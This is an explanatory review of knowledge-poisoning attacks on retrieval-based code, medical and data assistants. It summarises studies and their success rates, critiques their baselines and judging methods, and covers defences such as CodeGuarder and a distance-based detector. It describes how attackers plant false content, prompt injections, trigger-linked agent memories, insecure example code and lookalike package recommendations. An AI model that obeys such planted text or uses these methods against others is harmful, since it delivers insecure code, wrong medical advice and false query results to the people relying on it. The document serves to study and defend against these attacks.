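# Harms from code generators, medical assistants and text-to-SQL agents when their knowledge sources are manipulated

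## How these assistants use outside knowledge and how it can be corrupted

A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and produces new text in reply to a request. Companies and researchers have built assistants for many trades on these models. Code generators write and edit software. Medical assistants answer clinicians' questions about drugs, diagnoses and individual patients. Text-to-SQL systems turn questions in ordinary language into SQL, the query language most databases use. Data agents write and run queries and analysis code over several rounds until they reach an answer.

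The model alone is seldom enough for this work, because its training stopped at some date and is unlikely to have included a particular hospital's patient notes or a particular firm's sales tables. The assistant therefore looks things up in a knowledge source, which may consist of documents, example code, patient records, table contents, comments explaining what a database column means, or a store of the assistant's own past work. The person asking the question usually did not write that material and has not checked it, and anyone able to change it has some chance of changing the answer. When someone deliberately adds or alters entries in a knowledge source to change the assistant's output, security researchers call it knowledge poisoning.

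### Three requests

When a developer asks a code generator for a function that downloads a file from a web address, the assistant typically searches the project's existing code for something similar, and perhaps a library's documentation or public examples on the web. It gives the model the best matches along with the request, and this text forms the context for that answer. Colleagues can change the project's code, maintainers can change the documentation, and almost anyone can post to a public forum. If a retrieved example skips a security check, the new function may skip it too, and the developer may or may not review the function before running it.

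When a clinician asks a medical assistant whether a drug is safe for a patient with failing kidneys, the assistant might retrieve passages from the medical literature, a drug reference, the hospital's guidelines and the patient's notes. These sources have different authors and standards of review. Journal articles are peer reviewed, for example, while a colleague may have typed the patient's notes at the end of a shift. The assistant gives advice, and the clinician decides whether to act on it.

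To write a query, a text-to-SQL system needs the names of tables and columns, the comments that describe them, often a few sample rows, and sometimes earlier questions with the queries that answered them. Database administrators control the table definitions, but the rows may come from web forms that customers fill in. The system then runs the query itself, and an analyst who asks for last quarter's revenue may see only a number, which looks plausible even if the query counted refunded orders as revenue.

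Attackers can corrupt such stores in several ways. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) lists malicious Wikipedia edits, fake news and hostile websites for systems that collect pages from the internet, and insiders for a company's private store. It cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. *PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds automated channels that take in new documents without review, and break-ins to the software that prepares documents for search.

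### How the assistant chooses what to read

The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means fetching passages relevant to a request and giving them to the model with the request. The component that does the fetching is the retriever. Before any request arrives, software splits the knowledge source into short entries and converts each one into a vector, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a request comes in, the retriever converts it the same way and scores every entry against it. For a request Q and an entry T the score is

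S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

where f_Q and f_T are the encoders that produce the two vectors and Sim measures how close the vectors are. The retriever sorts the entries by score and passes on the top few, the top k. In the main experiments of Zou and colleagues k was five, out of databases holding between 2.7 and 8.8 million passages. The model sees those five passages and nothing else from the store.

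The score measures how relevant an entry is, not whether it is true or who wrote it, and attacks on the store exploit this. Some assistants skip the ranking. If a database is small, the system can put its entire list of tables and comments into the context, so a doctored comment reaches the model with every request.

### Four routes to a corrupted answer

The simplest way to corrupt a knowledge source is to put false content in it. The poisoned entry misstates a fact, a rule or a coding pattern, but contains no instructions to the model. For example, a medical guideline might give the wrong dose, or a database column comment might define revenue incorrectly. A reader without outside knowledge can't tell such an entry from any other.

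In prompt injection, the entry contains text that the model treats as an instruction, although it comes from someone with no authority to instruct it. Zou and colleagues compared planted instructions with planted false content on models that are now several generations old. On Natural Questions, a public set of real search-engine questions, planted instructions produced the attacker's answer for 62% of target questions, and false content did so for 97%. Much of that gap arose because the retriever returned fewer of the planted instructions. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article, the retriever returned nearly all the planted texts of both kinds. The figures there were 93% and 99%, which suggests that these older models followed false content about as readily as instructions once either was retrieved.

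A third target is the agent's memory. Some agents store past requests with their solutions and use the closest matches as examples when handling new requests. A poisoned memory can mislead an agent by setting a bad example, even if it contains no false statements or commands. In an attack called AgentPoison, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted a handful of fake request-and-solution pairs tied to a short trigger phrase. When a request contained the phrase, the agent tended to retrieve the planted pairs and copy them. When it didn't, the agent's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on average. If an agent saves its own finished tasks, anyone whose requests it saves is in effect adding to its memory.

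Unlike knowledge-base poisoning, training-data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, so the fault lies in the model itself. The fault can appear even when the retriever fetches nothing, and cleaning the knowledge source does not remove it. The attacker also needs different access. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, points out that poisoning a knowledge base requires no contact with the model's internal weights. Zou and colleagues argue that corrupting the training of a model released by a large technology company would be hard, whereas a wiki page is open to edits. That argument is weaker for a small model that an unknown party has retrained and published.

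Terminology varies between authors. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts malicious memory content as knowledge poisoning and treats instructions hidden in retrieved content as a separate category. A single entry can contain both a false fact and an instruction, but the distinction matters because a filter that looks for instructions will miss an ordinary sentence that gives the wrong dose.

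### Fetched, then followed

For the three routes that run through a knowledge source, two things have to happen before the poison does any harm. The retriever must fetch the poisoned entry, and the model must follow it. In symbols:

P(harmful output) = P(fetched) × P(followed, given fetched)

This way of splitting the problem goes back to *PoisonedRAG*, which also began the current line of research. Earlier attacks could get strings of random characters fetched for many questions, but those strings did not steer the answer. Zou and colleagues wanted texts that would be fetched and also steer the answer. They picked 100 questions from each of three public datasets, chose a wrong answer for each question, and added five texts per question to the database. They assumed an attacker who could neither see the database nor query the model. With PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, the attack produced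 the chosen wrong answer for 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO, a collection of web passages.

Their comparison attacks rarely succeeded when one condition was not met. On Natural Questions, texts that matched the question but made no false claim filled all five places in the context, but the attacker's answer appeared for only 3% of questions. Texts that were tuned to steer the model but did not resemble the question never reached the context, and the attacker's answer appeared for 2% of questions.

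The formula also explains why the poisoned share of a store is a poor guide to the risk. Consider an invented example. A company's data agent draws on 10,000 entries and reads the three best matches for each request. Someone has altered a single entry, the note that defines quarterly revenue. The poisoned share is 0.01%, and if the retriever picked entries at random the note would turn up in 3 requests out of 10,000. But the retriever picks by relevance, and the note is about revenue. Say it reaches the top three for 90% of revenue questions, and the model adopts its definition in 60% of those cases. Then for a revenue question

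P(harmful output) = 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54

If 20 of every 1,000 requests concern revenue, about 11 of them get wrong answers. If entries were picked at random, only about one request in 5,600 would get a wrong answer. Adding 90,000 entries about shipping and payroll lowers the poisoned share to 0.001%, but the 54% error rate on revenue requests doesn't change because none of the new entries competes with the note. If the attacker had altered an entry that is irrelevant to every question users ask, it would cause no harm at either database size. The real experiments follow the same pattern, with five texts in the Natural Questions database making up about two in a million.

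To isolate how readily a model follows poisoned entries it has been given, Zou and colleagues fixed how many of the five passages in the context were poisoned. The table gives the share of target questions for which the model then gave the attacker's answer.

| Poisoned passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
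| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

One poisoned passage retrieved with four ordinary ones determined the answer about half the time. That rate is less surprising given how few of the ordinary passages tend to support the correct answer. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked 50 questions from Natural Questions and found that for most of them, fewer than three of the five retrieved passages supported the correct answer. The rest were on topic but didn't help answer the question. A poisoned entry therefore often competes with only one or two passages that support the correct answer.

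Increasing k, the number of entries retrieved, makes a poisoned entry more likely to be included but also places it among more other entries. In the *PoisonedRAG* tests, the second effect dominated once k exceeded the number of planted texts, and the attack succeeded less often. Repeated searching may also weaken the attack. When *PoisonedRAG* tested an agent that searched over several rounds, the success rate fell to 72%, 58% and 52% on the three question sets, which is still high.

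The formula covers only the assistant's output. Whether damage follows depends on what the rest of the system does with that output, which Chen and colleagues measured on a driving agent. With GPT-3.5 and one type of retriever, every fetched example was poisoned in 80.0% of cases, and the agent chose the attacker's action in 68.5% of those. Multiplying the two gives 54.8%, close to the 56.8% of all cases in which the intended effect on the road, such as a collision, occurred. (The slight excess presumably comes from fetches that mixed good and bad examples.) With a version of Llama 3, the same multiplication gives 73.9%, but the intended effect occurred in only 54.7% of cases, so something between the chosen action and the road prevented part of the harm. There may be nothing comparable to prevent harm from the analyst's query, which runs at once.

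A later attack, *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026), uses only one document per question, which presents the wrong answer as a recent correction to accepted knowledge. Lu, Li and colleagues tested it on four small models, of 4 to 8 billion parameters, with 100 questions from each of the same three sets. The attack succeeded for 86–91% of questions on Natural Questions, 74–80% on HotpotQA and 61–63% on MS-MARCO. The *PoisonedRAG* method, limited to one document in the same set-up, succeeded for 30–46% on Natural Questions.

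The highest of those numbers are somewhat suspect. The Natural Questions index held only 115 to 127 clean passages beside the 100 poisoned ones, so the retriever had little else to return, and 47% of what it fetched was poisoned, including documents written for other questions. The MS-MARCO index was larger, with 9,139 clean passages, and the retriever returned a poisoned document for only 66% of questions, which explains much of the lower success rate. Even that index is about a thousandth of the full collection. However, when Lu and colleagues varied a HotpotQA index from 1,000 to 100,000 clean documents, their attack's success rate changed less than that of the rival attack they compared it with. Each figure comes from a single run, and none of these experiments used a model near the present frontier. The results establish that one document can be enough, but they are weak evidence of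 how often it would be enough in a large store with a current model.

### Success rates and baseline rates

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker's intended output appears. Studies define "appears" differently, and they nearly always count only the questions the attacker targeted, so a rate of 97% does not mean that 97% of the assistant's output is wrong. Models also sometimes make the mistake the attacker wanted without any poisoning. Measuring the effect of poisoning therefore requires a baseline rate, which is how often the same error appears when nothing has been poisoned.

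In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, on 100 HotpotQA questions, first with a clean database and then with a poisoned one. The attacker's answer appeared in 17 replies with the clean database, 60 with one poisoned passage, and 96 with five. Of the 60, 14 had also contained the attacker's answer with the clean database, and 46 were new. When they removed the poisoned passage, the attacker's answer disappeared from 45 of those 46.

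Even 46% may overstate the attack's success rate. Like most studies, this one first scored replies by searching for the attacker's answer as a text string, so a reply that mentions the false claim in order to reject it counts as a success. Dahal and Xiong therefore had a second model judge whether each reply endorsed the claim. It found 35 endorsements among the 100 replies and could not decide on 9. The same replies thus give a success rate of 60%, 46% or 35%, depending on what counts as success. The choice matters less when planted text heavily outweighs genuine text. Zou and colleagues, who planted five texts per question, measured a success rate of 97% for GPT-4 by string matching and 92% by hand.

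Baselines also change comparisons between models. Dahal and Xiong repeated the one-passage test with a much larger Llama model, which gave the attacker's answer to 57 of 100 questions, against 60 for the small model. Without the poisoned passage, the larger model gave that answer 8 times and the small one 17 times, so the poison added 49 such replies for the larger model and 43 for the small one. With only 100 questions this difference may well be noise, but the results don't support a claim that the larger model resisted better. Lu and colleagues correct for the baseline by counting an attack as successful only if the clean reply had not already adopted the false answer.

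The error rate without an attack matters more when the attacker's intended error is less specific. The system in the *PoisonedRAG* tests answered 30% of the Natural Questions targets incorrectly when it wasn't attacked, but seldom with the attacker's wrong answer. The three assistants would probably show the same contrast. Without poisoning, a model is unlikely to give the exact wrong dose an attacker chose, but it might still download a file insecurely, because models write insecure code from clean examples too. As a hypothetical example, if a generator omits a security check in 30 of 100 functions with clean examples and in 40 of 100 with poisoned ones, the attack success rate is 40%, but the poison accounts for only ten percentage points of it.

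## Experiments on code generators

Secure and insecure code often differ by a single step, and both versions usually do what the developer asked for. An attacker who plants insecure example code therefore only needs the model to leave that step out.

### From a file name to a file

Suppose a developer asks an assistant for a function that lets website users download log files. The browser sends a file name, and the function adds that name to the path of the log folder, opens the file and returns its contents. A secure version first checks that the resulting path is still inside the log folder. Without that check, a user can send a name that leads out of the folder and read other files on the server, including ones that hold passwords. Programmers call this weakness path traversal. It is number 22 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard list of software weakness types.

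Security analysts trace such a flaw as a path through the program from a source, where untrusted data enters, to a sink, where the program does something dangerous with it. Here the source is the file name and the sink is the command that opens the file. The steps in between may copy, join or tidy the data, and the code is vulnerable if none of them makes the data safe. *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) gives a log-download function as an example. The secure version checks the file's location, but the altered version only trims stray spaces from the file name. Because both versions have the same name, inputs and purpose, a retriever treats both as texts about downloading log files.

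Other weaknesses also arise when a program handles user input unsafely. In SQL injection (CWE-89), text a user typed becomes part of a database command. In a buffer overflow (CWE-120), the user's text runs past the memory the program set aside for it.

### Vulnerable code from real projects

*Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when code like this gets into the store. The experiments used 12,053 functions in C, C++, Java and Python from ReposVul, a public collection of real vulnerabilities, with each function in a vulnerable and a repaired version. The repaired versions formed the clean store, and the attacker added vulnerable ones. The assistant received requests describing functions from the same collection. In the main tests, the retriever passed on only one example per request,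 and a language model, DeepSeek-V2.5, classified the new code as vulnerable or not.

In the first scenario, the attacker knew the requests in advance and added the vulnerable functions that best matched each one. The table shows the share of generated code that the judge labelled vulnerable. JINA is a retriever that compares meanings, and BM25 is an older kind that counts shared words. All four models date from 2023 or 2024.

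| Model | JINA, clean | JINA, 1 added | JINA, 9 added | BM25, clean | BM25, 1 added | BM25, 9 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 47% | 27% | 30% | 33% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18% | 34% | 37% | 22% | 28% | 33% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 29% | 48% | 53% | 27% | 33% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B | 25% | 44% | 50% | 28% | 33% | 35% |

The paper's best-known figure is that one poisoned example can compromise up to 48% of the generated code. That figure comes from CodeLlama with JINA, but 29% of CodeLlama's output was vulnerable even with a clean store, so the poison added 19 percentage points. It added 16 points for GPT-4o and Llama-3.

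The two-condition formula helps explain these numbers. With JINA and one added function, the retriever returned vulnerable code for 38% of requests. The other 62% got the same example as before, so the whole 19-point rise in CodeLlama's vulnerable output should come from the 38%. Within that group, its vulnerable share must have risen by about 50 points (0.19 / 0.38), and GPT-4o's by about 42. Adding more vulnerable functions made little difference because the assistant still received only one example, and nine additions raised the share of requests given vulnerable code only from 38% to 42%.

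BM25 returned vulnerable code for only 5% of requests, largely because it is a worse retriever. It ranked the right function first for 14% of requests, against 79% for JINA, so the better retriever was easier to poison. With nine functions added, BM25 passed vulnerable code to the model for 7% of requests, yet Llama-3's rate of vulnerable code rose by 11 points. Poisoning can account for at most 7 points of that rise, so the rest must have another cause, perhaps inconsistent judging.

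The judge agreed with Lin and colleagues' manual review on 72% to 84% of samples, depending on the language. If it errs equally often on clean and poisoned runs, its errors shrink the measured difference between them, so the errors alone don't undermine the JINA results. But they make the clean rates of 18% to 29% rough estimates.

In the second scenario, the attacker didn't know the requests and added vulnerable counterparts of code typical of the store. This attack required far more added code. With JINA, adding about 2,400 functions, equal to 20% of the store, put vulnerable code in front of the model for 9% of requests and raised the share of CodeLlama's output that was vulnerable from 29% to 36%. Adding 9,642 functions, equal to 80% of the store, did so for 35% of requests, a slightly lower rate than with a single function chosen for a known request.

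Giving the models more retrieved examples did not weaken the attack in this experiment. With five vulnerable functions added per request, the average share of vulnerable outputs across the four models rose from 46% with one example to 49% with three. The share varied more by type of weakness. Among requests for which the retriever returned vulnerable code, 69% of outputs were vulnerable when the example contained path traversal, and 36% when it contained an unrestricted file upload. Without rates for each type in the absence of poisoning, however, it is unclear how much of that difference the poisoning caused.

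### Code altered to order

Gadey and colleagues tested an attacker who chooses which flaw to plant, rather than relying on vulnerabilities already present in real projects. They altered 85 secure functions, 65 in Java and 20 in C, so that each still did its job but contained one of ten chosen weaknesses. They also added a comment to each claiming that the code had dealt with the danger. The altered functions, one for each request the attacker expected, made up 0.7% of a store that also held 12,053 secure entries from ReposVul. The attacker could not see the store, the retriever or the model, and could only contribute to a public code source that someone might later copy into the store.

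The retriever searched the store, a second program re-ranked the results, and the top three went into the context. Gadey and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the altered entry was among those three and the new code contained the chosen weakness. All 85 entries reached the context. The attack succeeded for 68 of 85 requests with Qwen 3.5 9B, a small general model from 2026, for 79 with Code Llama 13B, and for 68 with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B. For Code Llama the formula gives

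P(harmful output) = 85/85 × 79/85 = 0.93

They then took 50 programming tasks from CyberSecEval, a public test set for code security. The tasks involved the same types of weakness, but the attacker had not prepared for any of them. An altered entry reached the context for eight tasks, and six of those eight outputs contained a weakness:

P(harmful output) = 8/50 × 6/8 = 0.12

These requests were protected mainly because the retriever seldom returned an altered entry. When it did, the model followed the entry in six of the eight cases. Eight cases are too few to estimate a reliable rate, and some of the six outputs might have been vulnerable even without the altered entry.

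The perfect retrieval score is less surprising given that each test request described the exact function that the altered entry implemented. Rewording the requests did not affect retrieval, and the attack on Code Llama still succeeded for 78 of 85. But the reworded requests still described the same function, so they remained a good match for the entry. Real developers' requests only partly overlap with what an attacker expects, so their risk is probably between the 12% and the 93%.

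Gadey and colleagues replaced the altered entries with secure versions and repeated the test on Code Llama to find out how often the weaknesses appear even without the altered entries.

| Weakness | Requests | Vulnerable, secure examples | Successful attacks, altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Operating-system command injection (CWE-78) | 5 | 3 | 5 |
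| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Memory read or written out of bounds (CWE-119) | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Buffer overflow (CWE-120) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Unsafe loading of stored objects (CWE-502) | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Server tricked into fetching an address (CWE-918) | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 25 | 79 |

The poisoning raised the number of outputs containing the weakness from 25 of 85 with secure examples to 79, an increase of 64 percentage points. The effect varied widely by type of weakness. In Code Llama's output, the share of functions with path traversal rose from half with secure examples to all with altered ones, while the share with code injection rose from one in ten to all.

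Removing the false comments but keeping the altered code reduced the number of successful attacks only from 79 to 77. The insecure pattern therefore accounted for nearly all the successes on Code Llama, and a filter that looked for suspicious claims in comments would have made little difference.

The secure counterparts may not have been well matched to the altered entries. Gadey and colleagues measured how closely Qwen's output resembled each version, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines wording, structure and data flow. The score was 0.594 against the altered entries and 0.169 against the secure functions they came from. If the two versions differed by only a line or two, as they do in the log-download example, the scores should be close. The gap suggests that many of the altered functions also differed from their originals in other ways. If the secure counterparts in the Code Llama test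 also fitted the requests less well, some of the 54 extra vulnerabilities may have arisen because the model copied altered entries that matched the request closely, but wrote code as it usually would when the clean examples were a poorer match.

Another language model, GLM-5.1, judged the outputs, and Gadey and colleagues report no check against human reviewers. They also had a second, smaller model judge the same 85 Qwen outputs. It found the chosen weakness in all 85, while GLM-5.1 had found it in 68. The published figures are the lower of the two, but changing the judge moved the result by 20 percentage points.

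Five or ten requests per weakness are also too few to rank the weaknesses. Eight successes in ten, for example, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%. The totals over 85 requests are more reliable. The difference between one in ten and ten in ten for code injection is hard to attribute to chance, while the difference between nine and ten for SQL injection could easily be chance.

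### Adding security advice to the context

Putting a warning next to an insecure example might stop a model from copying it. *Give LLMs a Security Course* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CodeGuarder, a defence based on this idea. Some of the same researchers ran the ReposVul tests.

CodeGuarder has its own store of security notes. A language model created it by going through thousands of repaired vulnerabilities and recording for each one what the code was meant to do, why it was vulnerable and how the developers fixed it. When a request comes in, a model splits it into smaller tasks, such as setting aside memory or copying text, and the system fetches notes for each task. It then ranks the tasks by how often models make the related mistakes and adds the notes for the five riskiest to the context, which still contains the poisoned example. For a function that writes status messages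 into memory, the notes might warn against a command that doesn't check how much space is available.

Lin and colleagues tested CodeGuarder with four models from 2023 or 2024 (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, CodeLlama-13B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B) on CyberSecEval tasks in C, C++, Java and Python. A rule-based program checked the output, so these results don't depend on a language model's judgement. The table gives the average share of outputs that the program passed as secure.

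| Store | Without CodeGuarder | With CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60.8% | 73.1% |
| Five vulnerable examples added for each known request | 50.6% | 66.5% |
| Vulnerable counterparts added for 10% of entries, requests unknown | 60.1% | 73.2% |

The paper reports a relative improvement of 31.53% under targeted poisoning, where CodeGuarder raised the share of secure code from 50.6% to 66.5%, or about 16 percentage points. Most of this gain has little to do with poisoning, since CodeGuarder also added 12 points when the store was clean. Targeted poisoning lowered the secure share by about 10 points without the defence and about 7 with it, so CodeGuarder removed roughly a third of the damage.

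This general improvement is still useful because stores assembled from public code contain insecure examples that no attacker put there. Lin and colleagues found that in CodeSearchNet, a common collection of open-source functions, 684 of the 841 Java functions that used random numbers generated them with a weak method. The security notes also did not make the models worse at programming. GPT-4o solved 73.2% of the tasks in MBPP, a set of short programming problems, on its first attempt with the notes and 72.8% without them.

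CodeGuarder's benefit depended on the language and the type of weakness. When the notes contained nothing on Rust, it raised the share of Rust output that was secure under poisoning only from 38.7% to 40.7%. With DeepSeek-V3, it prevented an average of 89% of memory-boundary errors (CWE-119) across the three conditions, but only 8% of path traversals, and about 4% of path traversals under targeted poisoning.

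Gadey and colleagues later ran CodeGuarder against their altered functions. Its advice hardly affected retrieval, and with Code Llama 84 of the 85 entries still reached the context. Its effect came from the second factor in the formula, how readily the model followed an entry in its context. Successful attacks fell by half with Qwen (from 68 to 34) and by about a quarter with Code Llama (from 79 to 60) and DeepSeek-Coder (from 68 to 51). Gadey and colleagues suggest that the advice works better on a general-purpose model than on models specialised in code. However, Qwen was both the only general-purpose model tested and the newest of the three, so the experiment cannot show which of these explains the difference.

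CodeGuarder again did little to stop path traversal on two of the models. The attack still succeeded for eight of ten requests on Code Llama, down from ten, and for nine of ten on DeepSeek-Coder. On Qwen it fell from seven to two, so the defense's effect on this weakness varies by model.

The tests did not measure how many vulnerable outputs Code Llama produces in the clean condition with CodeGuarder and secure examples. The 25 recorded in that condition came from Code Llama without a defence, so it is unclear how many of the 60 remaining successes the poison caused. If CodeGuarder also lowers the clean rate, as its developers' results suggest, the poison caused more than the 35 cases found by subtracting 25 from 60.

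### Documentation that recommends the wrong package

Most programs rely on packages, ready-made code that developers download from a public registry. Anyone can publish a package there, and a malicious one can run code on the developer's computer. Few developers would find such a package by accident, but an assistant can lead them to it by recommending it.

Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *ImportSnare*, tested this with poisoned documentation. They took documents containing example code for popular packages and added text that raised the documents' ranking, along with comments recommending a different package with a similar name. The attacker did not know the exact requests but had a collection of similar ones to practise on. The poisoned documents made up 0.02% to 2.81% of the store, depending on the package. An attack counted as successful only if the generated code imported the attacker's package,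 so mentions in comments or explanations were excluded.

Ye and colleagues ran 21 such tests on each model. All the models were released between 2023 and early 2025. The table shows five of the tests.

| Imitated package | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib (Python, charts) | 68% | 10% | 27% | 19% | 26% |
| pandas (Python, data tables) | 36% | 38% | 16% | 20% | 23% |
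| requests (Python, web access) | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| scraper (Rust, reading web pages) | 63% | 67% | 65% | 47% | 96% |
| moment (JavaScript, dates) | 9% | 12% | 5% | 16% | 14% |

The paper's summary reports success rates above 50% for popular libraries such as matplotlib. Among the large models, however, matplotlib exceeded 50% only on GPT-4o-mini. The 67% on GPT-4o comes from a single Rust package, and no JavaScript test exceeded 16% on the large models.

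The name of the false package strongly affected how often models imported it. Misspellings of well-known names mostly failed, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the models' tendency to correct typing errors. Names that suggested a safer or newer version succeeded more often. A name containing the word "malware" worked as well as most of the others, and DeepSeek-V3 imported that package in 53% of its tests.

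Some of these percentages are based on very few test requests. Every rate for the charting package seaborn is a multiple of one fifteenth, which implies about 15 test requests, and the rates for the package `requests` imply eight. A single success therefore changes the rate by about 7 points for seaborn and 13 for `requests`.

The baseline problem in the work on insecure code is much smaller here, because a model is unlikely to import an invented package by chance. When Ye and colleagues asked for a machine-learning package without providing any documents, DeepSeek-V3 named the same well-known one 100 times out of 100, and GPT-4o did so 98 times. Poisoning therefore caused nearly all the successful attacks that used invented names.

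The amount of poison the attack needs depends on the number of documents about the package, as in the revenue example of the previous section. With DeepSeek-V3 and matplotlib, the success rate began to rise once about 3% of the documents mentioning matplotlib were poisoned, or 0.01% of the whole store. The choice of retriever matters even more. The attackers prepared their documents with one retriever, and the success rate often fell sharply when the assistant used a different one. For scikit-learn, a machine-learning package, success on GPT-4o-mini fell from 45% to 13% with one replacement and to zero with two others. Those retrievers still returned two or three poisoned documents among the ten, so the attack evidently needed more of them to succeed.

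Ordinary code checks wouldn't reveal this attack, because the danger is in the imported package, and the code that imports it can be sound. In three tests on DeepSeek-V3, automatic checkers found no significant difference in security problems between code written with clean documentation and code written with poisoned documentation. Ye and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 to look for suspicious content in the retrieved documents, the full prompt and the finished code, but it missed much of the poison at every stage. A list of approved packages would block packages with invented names, but the researchers point out that it would also push developers further towards the few packages that models already favour.

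The success rates measure only whether the generated code imports the attacker's package. For harm to follow, the attacker must have published the package, and the developer must install it and run the code. As of 2025, Ye and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind on a code generator's retrieved documentation.

### Larger models and models that reason

Gadey and colleagues tested only small models, with 9 to 16 billion parameters, and switched off any built-in reasoning, so the models wrote code without first working through the problem. A larger model, or one that reasons before it answers, might notice a missing check. The other experiments partly test this idea, although none used a model close to the current frontier.

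Model size gave little protection in Lin and colleagues' ReposVul tests, where one vulnerable function added 16 points for both GPT-4o and the far smaller Llama-3-8B. In the CodeGuarder tests without the defence, targeted poisoning lowered the share of secure code by 12 points for GPT-4o and 8 for CodeLlama. In *ImportSnare*, GPT-4o imported the false package more often than the smaller GPT-4o-mini in nine of the 21 tests, less often in six and equally often in six.

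The *ImportSnare* results also include DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base as DeepSeek-V3. R1 imported the false package more often than V3 in nine tests, less often in eight and equally often in four. On this evidence, reasoning alone did not make a model less likely to import an unfamiliar package. This may not hold for missing security checks, because a model can find those by examining the code but can't tell from a name alone whether a package is malicious. R1 dates from January 2025, and the tests measured a single answer, without letting the model run or review its code first.

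## Experiments on medical assistants

Medical errors can be harder to spot than a missing security check in a program, because two competent doctors may read the same X-ray differently. Researchers have given medical assistants false information in two ways. Some poisoned the library an assistant searches, which may hold textbook passages, research abstracts, or old X-rays with their reports. Others put a false detail in the patient's notes or the conversation, which the model reads regardless of what the retriever returns.

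### Planting a document in a medical library

*On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a planted document reaches the top of the search results. It used three libraries: 18 medical textbooks cut into about 126,000 passages, the clinical reference StatPearls with about 301,000, and a random sample of two million abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. Three retrievers, released between 2020 and 2023, searched these libraries using three sets of medical exam questions and two sets of research questions. The attackers wanted to deliver five kinds of text: invented personal details, invented diagnoses and three collections of false general-knowledge statements. This makes 225 combinations of library, retriever, question set and kind of text.

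Each planted document combined the wording of an expected question with the attacker's text. An attack counted as successful if the document ranked among the top two results for that question. Success rates ranged from 58% to 100%. For MedQA, whose questions describe a patient at length, the rate was at least 95% in all 45 combinations.

No language model answered questions in these tests, so the rates estimate only the first factor in the formula, the chance that the retriever fetches the poison. An assistant that received a false claim about a Dutch national holiday alongside a cardiology question would probably ignore it.

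The attack works with so many kinds of text because of how retrievers represent documents. Let f be the retriever's encoder, q the question, T the attacker's text, and q+T the two joined together. Adding T shifts the question's vector by some amount v. Xian and colleagues found that when q and T have little in common, v is almost at right angles to f(q), so that

f(q) · f(q+T) ≈ f(q) · f(q) + f(q) · v ≈ f(q) · f(q)

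The retriever uses the dot product as its relevance score, so the planted document scores almost as high against the question as the question does against itself. With Contriever, a general-purpose retriever, the question's score against itself averaged 2.95, and the added text changed it by only 0.05 to 0.13.

Genuine passages score much lower. With Contriever, the five highest-scoring textbook passages averaged 15% to 28% of the score the question gets when compared with itself. With MedCPT, a retriever trained on medical searches, they averaged 45% to 69%. Textbook paragraphs explain a subject, and few resemble an exam question.

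The attacker doesn't need to know the exact question, because a reworded question has a similar vector. When GPT-4 reworded the questions, success rates on the textbook library were between 52% and 98%. The decrease was slight for MedQA, but in the worst case the rate fell from 81% to 52%, although Xian and colleagues call the decrease slight. In another test, on PubMed, GPT-4 wrote 100 questions of the sort doctors might ask, and the attack succeeded for about 92% of them.

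Some of the paper's conclusions are less secure. Xian and colleagues report that the choice of library made little difference. But for Contriever and MedCPT, 42 of the 50 success rates for PubMed are identical to those for StatPearls to two decimal places. Such a match is very unlikely for two libraries so different in size and content, so the table may contain a mistake. Xian and colleagues also suggest that questions from one research set, PubMedQA, are easy targets because they are long. But by their own count, those questions average 24 tokens (words or parts of words), about the same as questions in a set with much lower success rates.

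It is also uncertain how easily an attacker could alter the knowledge source. Xian and colleagues argue that an attacker could add material to PubMed because it is publicly accessible. Anyone can read PubMed, but a journal usually has to accept an article before it appears there. A hospital's own collection of guidelines may be easier for an insider to change.

### Detecting documents that sit too close to a question

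Xian and colleagues also propose a detector. The defender first collects trusted documents related to the questions that need protection, and then measures how unusual each new document is compared with them:

s(X) = (X − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (X − μ)

Here X is the new document's vector, μ is the average vector of the trusted documents, and Σ describes how much those documents vary in each direction, with a small adjustment to keep the calculation stable. This measure, a version of the Mahalanobis distance, gives a high score to a document that departs from the average in a direction where trusted documents hardly vary, whereas ordinary distance treats all directions alike. Planted documents depart in this way because they stay close to the question, while genuine passages lie well away from it.

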